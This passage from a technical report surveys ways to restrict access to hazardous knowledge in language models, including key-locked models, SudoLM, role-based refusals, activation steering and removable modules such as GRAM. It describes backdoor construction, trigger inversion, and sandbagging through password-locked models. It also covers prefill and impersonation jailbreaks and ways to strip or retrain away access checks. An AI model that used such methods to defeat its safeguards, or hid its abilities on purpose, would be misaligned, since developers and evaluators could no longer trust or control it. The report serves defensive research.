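The paper's example has four tokens, *a* to *d*. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The main difference is that model 2 favors *a* much more strongly. The plain ratio between the models doesn't show this, because it is largest for *b*, *c* and *d*, which are ten times as likely in model 1. Token exposure does show it, with a value of about 7.2 for *a* in model 2 over model 1. If the system takes the smaller relative probability for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1,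 *a* gets a probability of 0.82, and its exposure over model 1 falls to about 1.6.

Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two models guarantees a lower maximum exposure than taking the minimum. The bound depends on how much the models disagree on average over all tokens. It is tighter for a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, where two similar models agree about most tokens.

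To give a user access to one category of documents, the developer takes the model trained without them and trains it further on that category. Both models then contain the information, so taking the minimum no longer blocks it.

Segal and colleagues tested the method on recipes and film reviews, treating each type of dish or each film as a separate category. The highest exposure they observed was 4.69, compared with 13 billion when the system averaged the two models' probabilities. On recipes that a user was allowed to see, the method had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 16.9, compared with 15.6 for an unprotected model trained on everything and 27.9 for separate models for each category.

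The base model had 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the proof does not depend on size. The requirement that the two sets share no secrets is a bigger obstacle for dual-use knowledge. A company may separate its payroll from its product designs, but knowledge of viral surface proteins is harder to separate. If both models learn it, the minimum gives no protection. The bound also applies to one token at a time, so small exposures can multiply over a long answer.

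### Training a key check into a model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Researchers usually study backdoors as attacks, in which a malicious trainer plants the rule and the model's owner tries to uncover it. A key-conditioned model gives restricted answers only when its input contains a secret key or role label, which acts as the trigger. Here the developer plants the rule, and the attacker is an unauthorized person who tries to uncover it. A proof that backdoors are easy to uncover therefore helps owners of attacked models, but it also means that key-conditioning is a weak way to restrict access.

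Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something of this kind for rules that enter a model only through labeled training examples. For a lock, the examples would be prompts with a valid key, paired with restricted answers, and prompts without one, paired with refusals. SudoLM, a system that unlocks restricted answers when a secret key is in the prompt, learns its rule from examples like these. Translated to a lock, the argument runs as follows:

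1. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the prompt *x* contains a valid key and 0 if it doesn't. The developer labels *m* prompts with *V* and trains the model on them.
2. The lock works if the trained model unlocks for nearly all new prompts with a valid key and refuses nearly all others.
3. Running the trained model on a new prompt and checking whether it unlocks is then a way to compute *V*. Training has turned *m* labeled examples into a procedure that computes *V* for new prompts, which is what it means to learn *V*.
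4. The developer's secret affected the training only through the labels. Someone else with *m* labeled examples of the same kind can therefore run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of the check.

Cryptographers design signatures so that nobody without the verification key can learn from examples to tell valid signatures from forgeries. By the same argument, no efficient training on labeled examples can teach a model to make that check. A developer can therefore train a model to make only checks that other people could also learn.

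Moving the secret elsewhere does not help. If the key is in the input, anyone who can see the whole input can read the key. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the four steps apply again.

Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and a matching set of non-triggers, the models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Models trained separately to reconstruct the rule from equally many examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both groups scored about 50%, the same as chance, even though the first group had memorized most of its training examples.

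Despite this result, someone who has the weights may be unable to find the key. Reconstructing the check takes examples of valid keys, and a thief who has only the weights may have none. The thief can test any string by running the model, but random guesses will almost never hit a long key. Trigger inversion methods search a model's weights for strings that set off a hidden rule. In Kaneko's tests, one such method supplied good enough examples when the rule required up to eight secret strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. A copy of the check also only recognizes valid keys and may not help anyone produce one. If the key is a single fixed password, though, one valid example reveals it.

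### Writing a signature check into the weights

A developer can get around Kaneko's result by building the check into the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching verification key into an extra part of the network, which treats a portion of every input as a message and its signature. The extra part determines the output if the signature is valid, and otherwise leaves the original network's output unchanged.

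As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can produce a new valid input, even after reading the verification key in the weights and seeing many valid inputs. A lock needs this property because one user's signed input should not help another person forge one. Further training usually leaves the check intact, because the extra part has no effect on ordinary inputs and so receives no training signal. Someone with the weights may notice the extra part, which would spoil an attack but would not harm a lock that the developer has announced.

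Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a rule completely in some simple networks by tampering with the random numbers used in training. But anyone who compares one triggering input with the original input can make other triggering inputs, so this version would control access poorly. It is still unknown whether a naturally trained network can contain a rule that is both hidden and impossible to copy.

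Kaneko describes a construction for transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, aiming to prevent even someone who has the weights from triggering the hidden behavior.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why the method of installation matters. It analyzes a game in which an attacker chooses a backdoored function from a given class, and a defender with the function's full description must tell whether a particular input is the trigger. The defender can win efficiently if an efficient method can learn every function in the class from examples. If the class includes all circuits of moderate size, the attacker can prevent the defender from winning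 by using cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. Kaneko's limit therefore comes from training on examples, and it need not apply to networks written by hand.

### Hosted services and copied weights

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, add a signature check to an image classifier to authenticate users, as an AI developer might. On a test with ten categories, the system classified 92.3% of images correctly with a valid key and 9.9% with an invalid one, about what guessing would give. But the network computes its normal prediction in both cases, and an added step scrambles it if the key is invalid. Someone with a copy of the system could delete that step without forging a signature. Ngo and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to users who can only send queries.

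The conditions behind Kaneko's result differ in the same way between a hosted service and a copied model:

| Condition | Person with stolen or published weights | User of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Can read the weights | Yes | No |
| Can read a key that the server adds to the input | Only if the key leaked too | No, unless the model repeats it |
| The whole check is inside the model | Only if the developer built it that way | Not if ordinary code checks the credential first |
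| Has labeled examples of valid keys | Only from a leak, a key holder or a search of the weights | Only from a key holder |

A hosted service can avoid most of these conditions. Ordinary code on the server can verify a signed token and then add to the prompt a secret string that the user never sees. The model only has to recognize that string, which is easy to train. Kaneko's proof rules out training the model to verify signed tokens by itself. The secret string does not protect against decomposition, which works through answers that need no key.

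With copied weights, more of the conditions hold, but an attacker may not need to reconstruct the check, because it may be easier to remove it or retrain the model to answer without a key. A signature prevents forged credentials, but in these designs it only controls which output appears. The weights that produce the restricted answer are still in the file and still work. The developer could encrypt those weights, but an authorized user who decrypted them on their own machine could then pass them on.

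## Experiments that train a model to require a key or role

Several research groups have trained key-conditioned models and measured how often they refuse users without the key. The same kind of training is also used in safety testing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether testers can bring out an ability that a model has but does not show. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, then tried to recover it without the password.

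### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability by fine-tuning (further training) a capable model on two sets of examples. One set paired prompts containing a password with a strong model's answers, and the other paired prompts lacking the password with a much weaker model's answers. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion whenever the password was missing. The locked model wrote bad code instead of refusing, so a user without the password might not have noticed the lock.

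A little fine-tuning on correct answers, without the password, undid this. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a whole solution.

People without correct answers could often unlock the model too, if they could recognize a correct answer. In one method, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program scored the attempts, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. Repeating this restored most of the model's performance at programming and at explaining errors in code. The method did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct attempts to learn from.

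Giving each subject its own password added little protection. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model with separate passwords on 512 correct answers from one subject, they usually unlocked the other subjects as well, although the effect varied between subjects on the exam questions. Separate keys for virology and hacking might therefore not protect the two subjects independently against someone who can retrain the model. Tiny models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later, but this was still not much data.

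These attacks require access to the weights or to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. They don't show that a user who can only send text could unlock it, but Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. If so, testers can learn less from them about deceptive models, and developers have less reason to rely on passwords for access control. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers as a strong way to recover hidden abilities.

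### SudoLM

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used similar training to control access. The key is a string of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which looks like gibberish in several languages. It goes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. When the researchers put the key in the user's message instead, the model treated it as garbled text and tried to translate it.

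The training method, direct preference optimization, gives the model two answers to the same prompt and trains it to favor one of them. SudoLM uses three kinds of pairs:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key and restricted question | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question alone | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Ordinary question | Detailed answer | Refusal |

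Let *c* be the whole prompt, including the key if there is one, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. Let *f* be the probability that the model gives an answer, and *f*₀ the same probability before this training. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L* = −log *σ*( *β* log [*f*(*y*₊ | *c*) / *f*₀(*y*₊ | *c*)] − *β* log [*f*(*y*₋ | *c*) / *f*₀(*y*₋ | *c*)] ).

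Here *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If *β* is 1, the loss before training is 0.69, because both ratios are 1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each answer, so it does not reward erasing the restricted knowledge.

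Liu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the restricted subject was medicine, and the data were about 7,300 questions from an online forum with doctors' answers. They kept a fifth of these for testing and added 1,000 questions on other subjects. The second task used invented biographies of 200 authors, with 20 questions about each. They first trained the model to memorize all the biographies and then restricted 20 of them.

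The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's detailed answers that it should have given, and recall is the share of requests deserving a detailed answer that got one. Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 99.83 on the medical task and 97.06 on the authors task.

The second score is less impressive than it looks, because the model was supposed to answer 4,000 of the 4,400 test prompts, and a model with no lock would have scored 95.24. The locked model's precision of 98.88% and recall of 95.30% imply that it answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions without a key, or 11%. The same calculation gives 17% for the smaller of two Llama-2 models and about 1% for the larger one. The researchers had also built the training examples from these 400 questions, so the models might have answered a larger share of new questions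 about the same authors without a key. On the medical task, Llama-3-8B answered only about 0.5% of the restricted questions without a key.

The lock did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 65.2 to 63.9 after the medical training and to 61.5 after the author training. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same tasks caused most of that decline, lowering the score to 64.3 and 62.7 respectively.

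The medical model's MMLU score was 63.9 with and without the key. But MMLU includes medical subjects, so a lock on all of medicine should have lowered the score without the key. Either the lock did not extend to multiple-choice questions, or the scoring used the model's most probable answer letter and gave it no chance to refuse. Under either explanation, the medical knowledge was apparently available without the key.

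To test whether anyone could guess the key, Liu and colleagues tried random wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length. The models refused every restricted question, which is hard to reconcile with the about 43 answers that Llama-3-8B gave without a key. The test shows that arbitrary strings of tokens don't unlock the restricted answers, but it is little evidence about deliberate guessing, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by Llama-2, allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens.

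Liu and colleagues conclude that the lock requires an exact match, but they did not report trying keys with, say, nine correct tokens. If each correct token made the model slightly more likely to answer, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 320,000 attempts. The test also did not include jailbreaks, requests to repeat the system prompt, or the fine-tuning that had unlocked the password-locked models. Kaneko's result that other people can learn any check a model learns from examples is another reason to test the lock against attackers who have seen valid keys.

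Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access. If one virologist leaks the key, the developer has to retrain the model to replace it. A doctor with a key to medical knowledge can also access all of it. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses separate keys for general, programming and mathematics roles. Each training example appears twice, once with the key and the real answer, and once with no key and a marker that blocks the output. The paper describes this as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content".

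*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses a key that specifies how to rearrange a small part of the model's weights, instead of a key in the prompt. The restricted ability works only in the rearranged model. In tests with a new language, instruction-following and invented facts, the researchers found that nothing leaked into the public arrangement. The design is meant for models with published weights, where a key in the prompt gives the weakest protection.

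### Marking the user's identity in the wording

A secret key can leak because someone has to hold it. In *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), the server rewrites every question in one of two styles, depending on who has logged in, so users don't need a key. The main model learns to answer restricted questions written in one style and refuse those written in the other.

The server rewrites questions with a small language model. The researchers set aside tokens for the 500 most common words, which both styles may use, and randomly split the tokens for rarer words into two halves, one for each style. When the small model rewrites an authorized user's question, the system subtracts 10 from the score of every token in the other style's half, which makes those tokens about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. In one example, the authorized version of a physics question uses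 the word "essential" where the unauthorized version uses "necessary".

A person would hardly notice the difference, but the main model can learn it. An unauthorized user gains nothing by copying the authorized style, because the server rewrites that question too. Saha and colleagues say that publishing the word lists would not weaken the system. But the system depends on the login and gives no protection against a stolen password or someone who can send text directly to the main model.

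Saha and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 6,000 medical, legal and general-knowledge questions, each written in both styles. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on questions the server had not rewritten. The table shows the share of restricted questions each model refused when the user was unauthorized. The training questions came only from the two forums.

| Source of questions | GPT-4o, ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-4o, rewritten questions | GPT-4.1-mini, rewritten questions |
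|---|---|---|---|
| Medical forum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medical exams | 1% | 100% | 64% |
| Legal forum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal reasoning tests | 37% | 100% | 98% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that refused every medical question from the forum and almost none from the exams. Testing only on forum questions would have made the access control look perfect. SudoLM's medical result comes from this kind of test, which uses new questions from the same source as the training data. Rewriting the questions solved the problem for GPT-4o but only partly for the smaller model. It also led GPT-4o to wrongly refuse authorized users on 15% of the legal reasoning tests.

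The researchers also tried a jailbreak in which they presented the opening words of a helpful answer as the start of the model's own interrupted reply and asked the model to continue. The attack succeeded about 0.5% of the time against GPT-4o with rewritten questions, compared with 12% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning. Against GPT-4.1-mini it succeeded 23% to 44% of the time, depending on how many words the researchers supplied. When they gave GPT-4o the same attack in the authorized style, it answered 93% of the time, so the low rate does seem to come from the style. But this was only one attack, and its success depended heavily on the underlying model.

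### Roles in an organization

Companies usually need more than two levels of access. To teach models which permissions each role inherits, Almheiri and colleagues wrote four training examples for each question, each with a different role. The lowest role with permission and its immediate superior got access, while a role without permission and a nonexistent role did not.

The errors were concentrated in the cases that matter most, requests from real employees who lacked permission. With questions from the public dataset, the best small classifiers rejected almost every nonexistent role but only about 81% of these requests. Language models that wrote full answers rejected 66% to 76% of them. An unauthorized employee has a genuine role and asks a plausible question, so the model has to know exactly what each role is allowed to access.

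Writing roles as numbers such as "1.2" instead of job titles led to more wrongful grants and more wrongful refusals of access, but made garbled roles easier to reject.

In another test, Almheiri and colleagues put a false claim of authority, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", before the question. The model resisted 70% of these prompts, and 87% after training on similar ones.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* uses databases because it is hard to define exactly what a role should be allowed to see in free text. The model receives an English question, a description of the database and a list of the tables and columns that the user's role may read. It must either write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse. A short program can determine the correct decision by checking whether the role may read the tables and columns the question requires.

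The researchers compared a single model that both decides whether to refuse and writes the query with a two-step system, in which one model writes the query and a second checks it against the permissions. They measured each system's F1 score for refusals. Without worked examples in the prompt, the second step raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 on the simpler set of databases and from 0.70 to 0.85 on the more complex one. The other three models also improved. With worked examples in the prompt, the second step lowered GPT-4o-mini's score.

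A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored highest on the simpler databases, at 0.93. It scored only 0.66 on the complex databases, which it had not seen in training.

The researchers also measured how often a system granted a request that it should have refused, using permission lists of different lengths from the complex databases:

| Average length of the permission list | One model, with examples | Two-step system | Fine-tuned model |
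|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

The separate check reduced false permits for short and medium lists but did worse than the single model for long ones. A language model is therefore a poor choice for applying a long policy, especially when the program that produced the correct answers could have applied it instead. Smaller models also sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then gave the query anyway.

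### Steering a model's internal activations

Two methods from 2026 alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. The server looks up the user's permission and applies the matching change, so the user holds no key. Both rely on the observation that the same question produces measurably different activations when the model receives different permission instructions.

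In January, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called AAAC that needs no training. The developer runs sample questions for each permission class and averages the activations in a few middle layers. Each average is an anchor for that class. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the activations lie from the anchor for the user's own class. It lets the model answer if the distance is small and refuses if it is large. For distances in between, it adds a correction to the activation *h*:

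*v* = *α*(*c*ₚ − *h*) − *β* Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *h*).

Here *c*ₚ is the anchor for the user's class, and the sum covers the anchors *c*ⱼ for classes the user may not access. The first term pulls the activation toward the permitted anchor, and the second pushes it away from the others. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose there is only one, with the permitted anchor at 0, a single forbidden anchor at 10, and the activation at 4. With the researchers' settings of *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.02, the correction is 0.6 × (−4) − 0.02 × 6 = −2.52, which moves the activation to 1.48.

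Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on 11,000 invented questions for five company departments, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With AAAC, the models violated permissions 0.5% to 0.9% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt only stated the rules. But models without any rules did so only 2.5% to 4.7% of the time, so the ordinary questions were not a demanding test. The measure counted restricted terms in the output and could miss a secret expressed in other words.

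Prompts that impersonated another role succeeded about 90% of the time against models without rules, about 29% with written rules and about 9% with AAAC. Responses took 10% to 25% longer. The tests covered only single questions. Zhang and colleagues note that information can accumulate over longer conversations, which AAAC does not track.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, published in May, trained the correction instead of calculating it from averages. They found that permission instructions change activations mainly in a few directions. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit therefore learns a matrix *R* that extracts a small set of directions, *z* = *Rh*, and a separate adjustment for each permission level *k*. The new activation is

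*h*′ = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ − *z*).

The matrix *W*ₖ and the vector *b*ₖ determine how the activation changes for that level, and *R*ᵀ converts the change back to the full number of dimensions. The activation stays the same outside the chosen directions. The added numbers amount to less than 0.002% of the model's parameters.

The test used records from a simulated healthcare system, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. Without protection, the models revealed restricted details in about 97% of cases. Written rules reduced this to 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Permit reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%. The quality of permitted answers stayed close to that of the unprotected models. Under simple attack prompts, such as an instruction to pretend that the user was an administrator, Llama revealed restricted details in 1.0% of cases with Permit and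 14.0% with written rules.

These are the best figures among the role-based methods, but they concern an easier problem than dual-use knowledge because the sensitive records were in the prompt. If an accountant may not see a patient's diagnosis, the server can usually protect it completely by deleting that field before the model reads the record. The server cannot do this with restricted knowledge that a virologist might ask for, because that knowledge is stored in the model's weights.

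### Adaptive attackers and hazardous subjects

Most of these attack tests used a fixed set of prompts. A real attacker can read a refusal, change the request and try again, perhaps thousands of times with another model's help. The tests in *Chain-of-Authorization* come closer to this. The method trains a model to reason about the user's authorization before answering, and the researchers tested it against attacks written by people, attacks written by language models, and attacks that a program refined over repeated attempts. They report that it effectively suppressed unauthorized access in all three. Sun and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attackers may get past Permit, and they offer no formal guarantee. They recommend it as a supplement to existing access controls.

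The subjects were also mild: medicine, law, company business, databases and invented authors. Saha and colleagues explain that fine-tuning OpenAI's models on information about weapons or security flaws would have violated the terms of service. They say their approach "trivially extends" to such subjects, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Ordinary fine-tuning failed when the medical questions merely changed from forum posts to exam questions, and rewriting did not fully fix this for the smaller model.

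Dual-use subjects also have less distinct boundaries than SudoLM's invented authors, for whom the researchers supplied every fact and knew exactly which ones to restrict. Greenblatt and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem when they gave each group of questions its own password. When the groups were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, the models did better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it.

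Even a lock that worked perfectly on hazardous questions would leave the knowledge where fine-tuning might recover it, which modular pretraining tries to avoid.

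## Experiments that put restricted knowledge in a removable part

Fine-tuning cannot recover restricted knowledge that a model never learned. Developers can try to prevent a model from learning it through data filtering, which deletes restricted material from the training text before training. Authorized users then need separate models, and each set of permissions requires another training run.

If a developer trains a separately filtered model for each set of permissions, four restricted subjects require five training runs when each user may have access to at most one subject, and 2⁴ = 16 when users may have access to any combination. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce all of these versions in a single run. They judge it by how closely it matches the separately filtered models.

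### Modules that only some of the text can train

A language model consists of many layers, and each layer includes a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller block, an auxiliary module, for each restricted subject. If *E*₁ is the core and *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the modules for four subjects, the output for an input *x* is

*y* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*).

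Each indicator *m*ᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. A student would get (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a virologist (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Ordinary code on the server can set these numbers from a table of permissions. The virology module is off for everything the student asks, so the system doesn't have to recognize that a question concerns viral surface proteins.

During training, the model predicts the next token in a batch of text and then computes gradients, which specify how to adjust each parameter to predict better. GRAM controls which parameters each batch can adjust:

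- **Restricted text.** When the batch contains virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the papers. The core and the other shared parts of the network learn from them only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment.
- **General text.** The core runs and learns. With a probability of 0.2, one randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core gets used to working both with and without a module.

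Switching off the virology module later removes whatever only that module learned. Anything that the virology papers taught the core stays.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and they average this over a test set. Differences in loss are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more training than the last. The researchers therefore convert every loss to a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss.

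To do this, they fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss after *s* training steps:

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*).

Suppose *A* is 10, *s*₀ is 0 and *α* is 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology papers is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) = 3.98. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 4.27, which is 7% higher. The ordinary model reached that loss after (10 / 4.27)¹⁰ steps, or about 5,000, which is half of its training, so the compute ratio is 0.5.

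Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for removed ones. In practice, it cannot reach 0, because anyone who knows English can predict many of the words in a virology paper.

### Results on stories and dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a 26-million-parameter model trained on two million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They assigned four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, to separate modules and the other 44 to the core. They also tested an unlearning method, which trains a finished model to forget unwanted text, here by making its predictions on that text as uncertain as possible. The table shows average compute ratios.

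| Method | Core topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. But models trained on filtered data still scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is common to all the topics. In one example, a boy wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The robot version was fluent and fairly close to the missing topic.

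Roland and colleagues varied the probability that restricted text adjusts the core. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for the kept topic from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer therefore cannot provide both the best possible model for authorized users and the most thorough removal for unauthorized users. Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 did less harm. The ratio stayed near 0.9 for kept topics and rose modestly for removed topics, to at most 0.74.

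The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject supplied 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. The core learned from educational web pages, other code and general scientific papers. Because the core had learned from scientific papers, a high loss on virology would reflect missing knowledge, not an unfamiliar format. The web pages presumably covered some virology too, so the virology module held mainly what research papers add.

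GRAM again roughly matched filtering on the core, kept and removed subjects, with a fifth as much training. Virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. Turning on all four modules together did not weaken any of them, although the model had never trained with all four on. A user with several credentials could therefore have several modules on at once.

GRAM resisted the fine-tuning test mentioned earlier about as well as filtering did. In that test, Roland and colleagues trained on the same 512 passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. The passages amounted to 1.3% of the text on the subject in an ordinary model's training data.

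They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects. The researchers attribute the lower ratios to large models learning more facts that only the removed text contains, whereas small models mostly learn general language, which carries over to any subject.

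Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. The attacker always had 512 passages, which this report calculates from the published data sizes to be more than a fifth of the text on a subject at the smallest size and about 0.2% at the largest. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and they do not know whether the trend continues in commercial models. They also did not test the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could blur the separation.

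### Missing and wrong labels

Filtering and GRAM both require training text to be labeled by subject. Developers have too much text to label by hand, so they rely on classifiers that need little compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

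Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding half of them from a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering had to treat all unlabeled text as general, so the filtered model still learned the restricted subjects and had a compute ratio of 0.85 on them. With GRAM, unlabeled text trained the core and every module. When the modules were turned off after training, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, though general ability was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

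A likely reason is that labeled virology papers first make the virology module good at virology. Unlabeled virology papers then mainly adjust that module, because the model already relies mostly on it for the subject. Researchers call this absorption. Absorption may help less with a real classifier, which would tend to miss unusual documents rather than a representative half. The module would have no initial advantage on a technique that the labeled papers never covered.

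Shilov and colleagues studied absorption in a related method, selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of an ordinary network instead of adding modules. In their main experiment, the reserved part of each layer was 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | What runs | What learns |
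|---|---|---|
| Labeled restricted | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labeled general | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. With masking, text labeled as restricted never changes the shared parameters, whereas it can under GRAM's default settings.

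In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish ended up in the shared parameters. The share was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Gradients from unlabeled Spanish text also adjusted the reserved part much more strongly than those from English text, which fits the absorption account.

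They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier for the labels. A weak filter deleted the biology articles. A strict filter also deleted medicine, chemistry and the environment, where articles often contain some biology. Expressed as compute ratios, the results were:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
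|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. Masking was worse on everything else, partly because filtering freed computing time that was used to train on other articles.

The masked model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, needed only 13 million. However, the masked model recovered quickly at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

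The version with the reserved part in place matters just as much for access control, because authorized users would get it. With the settings behind these results, that version had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology, so a biologist with a valid credential would get a model with little knowledge of biology. Shilov and colleagues raised this ratio to 0.70 by enlarging the reserved part and letting biology text adjust more of the shared parameters. These changes also raised the ratio after removal to 0.12, which is worse than either filter. They call these findings early, and the experiment was designed to test removal.

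Wrong labels may matter more as models grow. Roland and colleagues found that filtering works better on larger models, but every label in their experiment was correct. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, in which the number needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If ordinary missed documents behave similarly, a filter that misses a fixed share of them will let through more than enough to influence larger models, because those models train on more text.

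### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

GRAM and gradient masking have to start with an untrained network, so they cannot help with models that developers already have. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduce REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge into a removable part of a finished model. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX works as follows:

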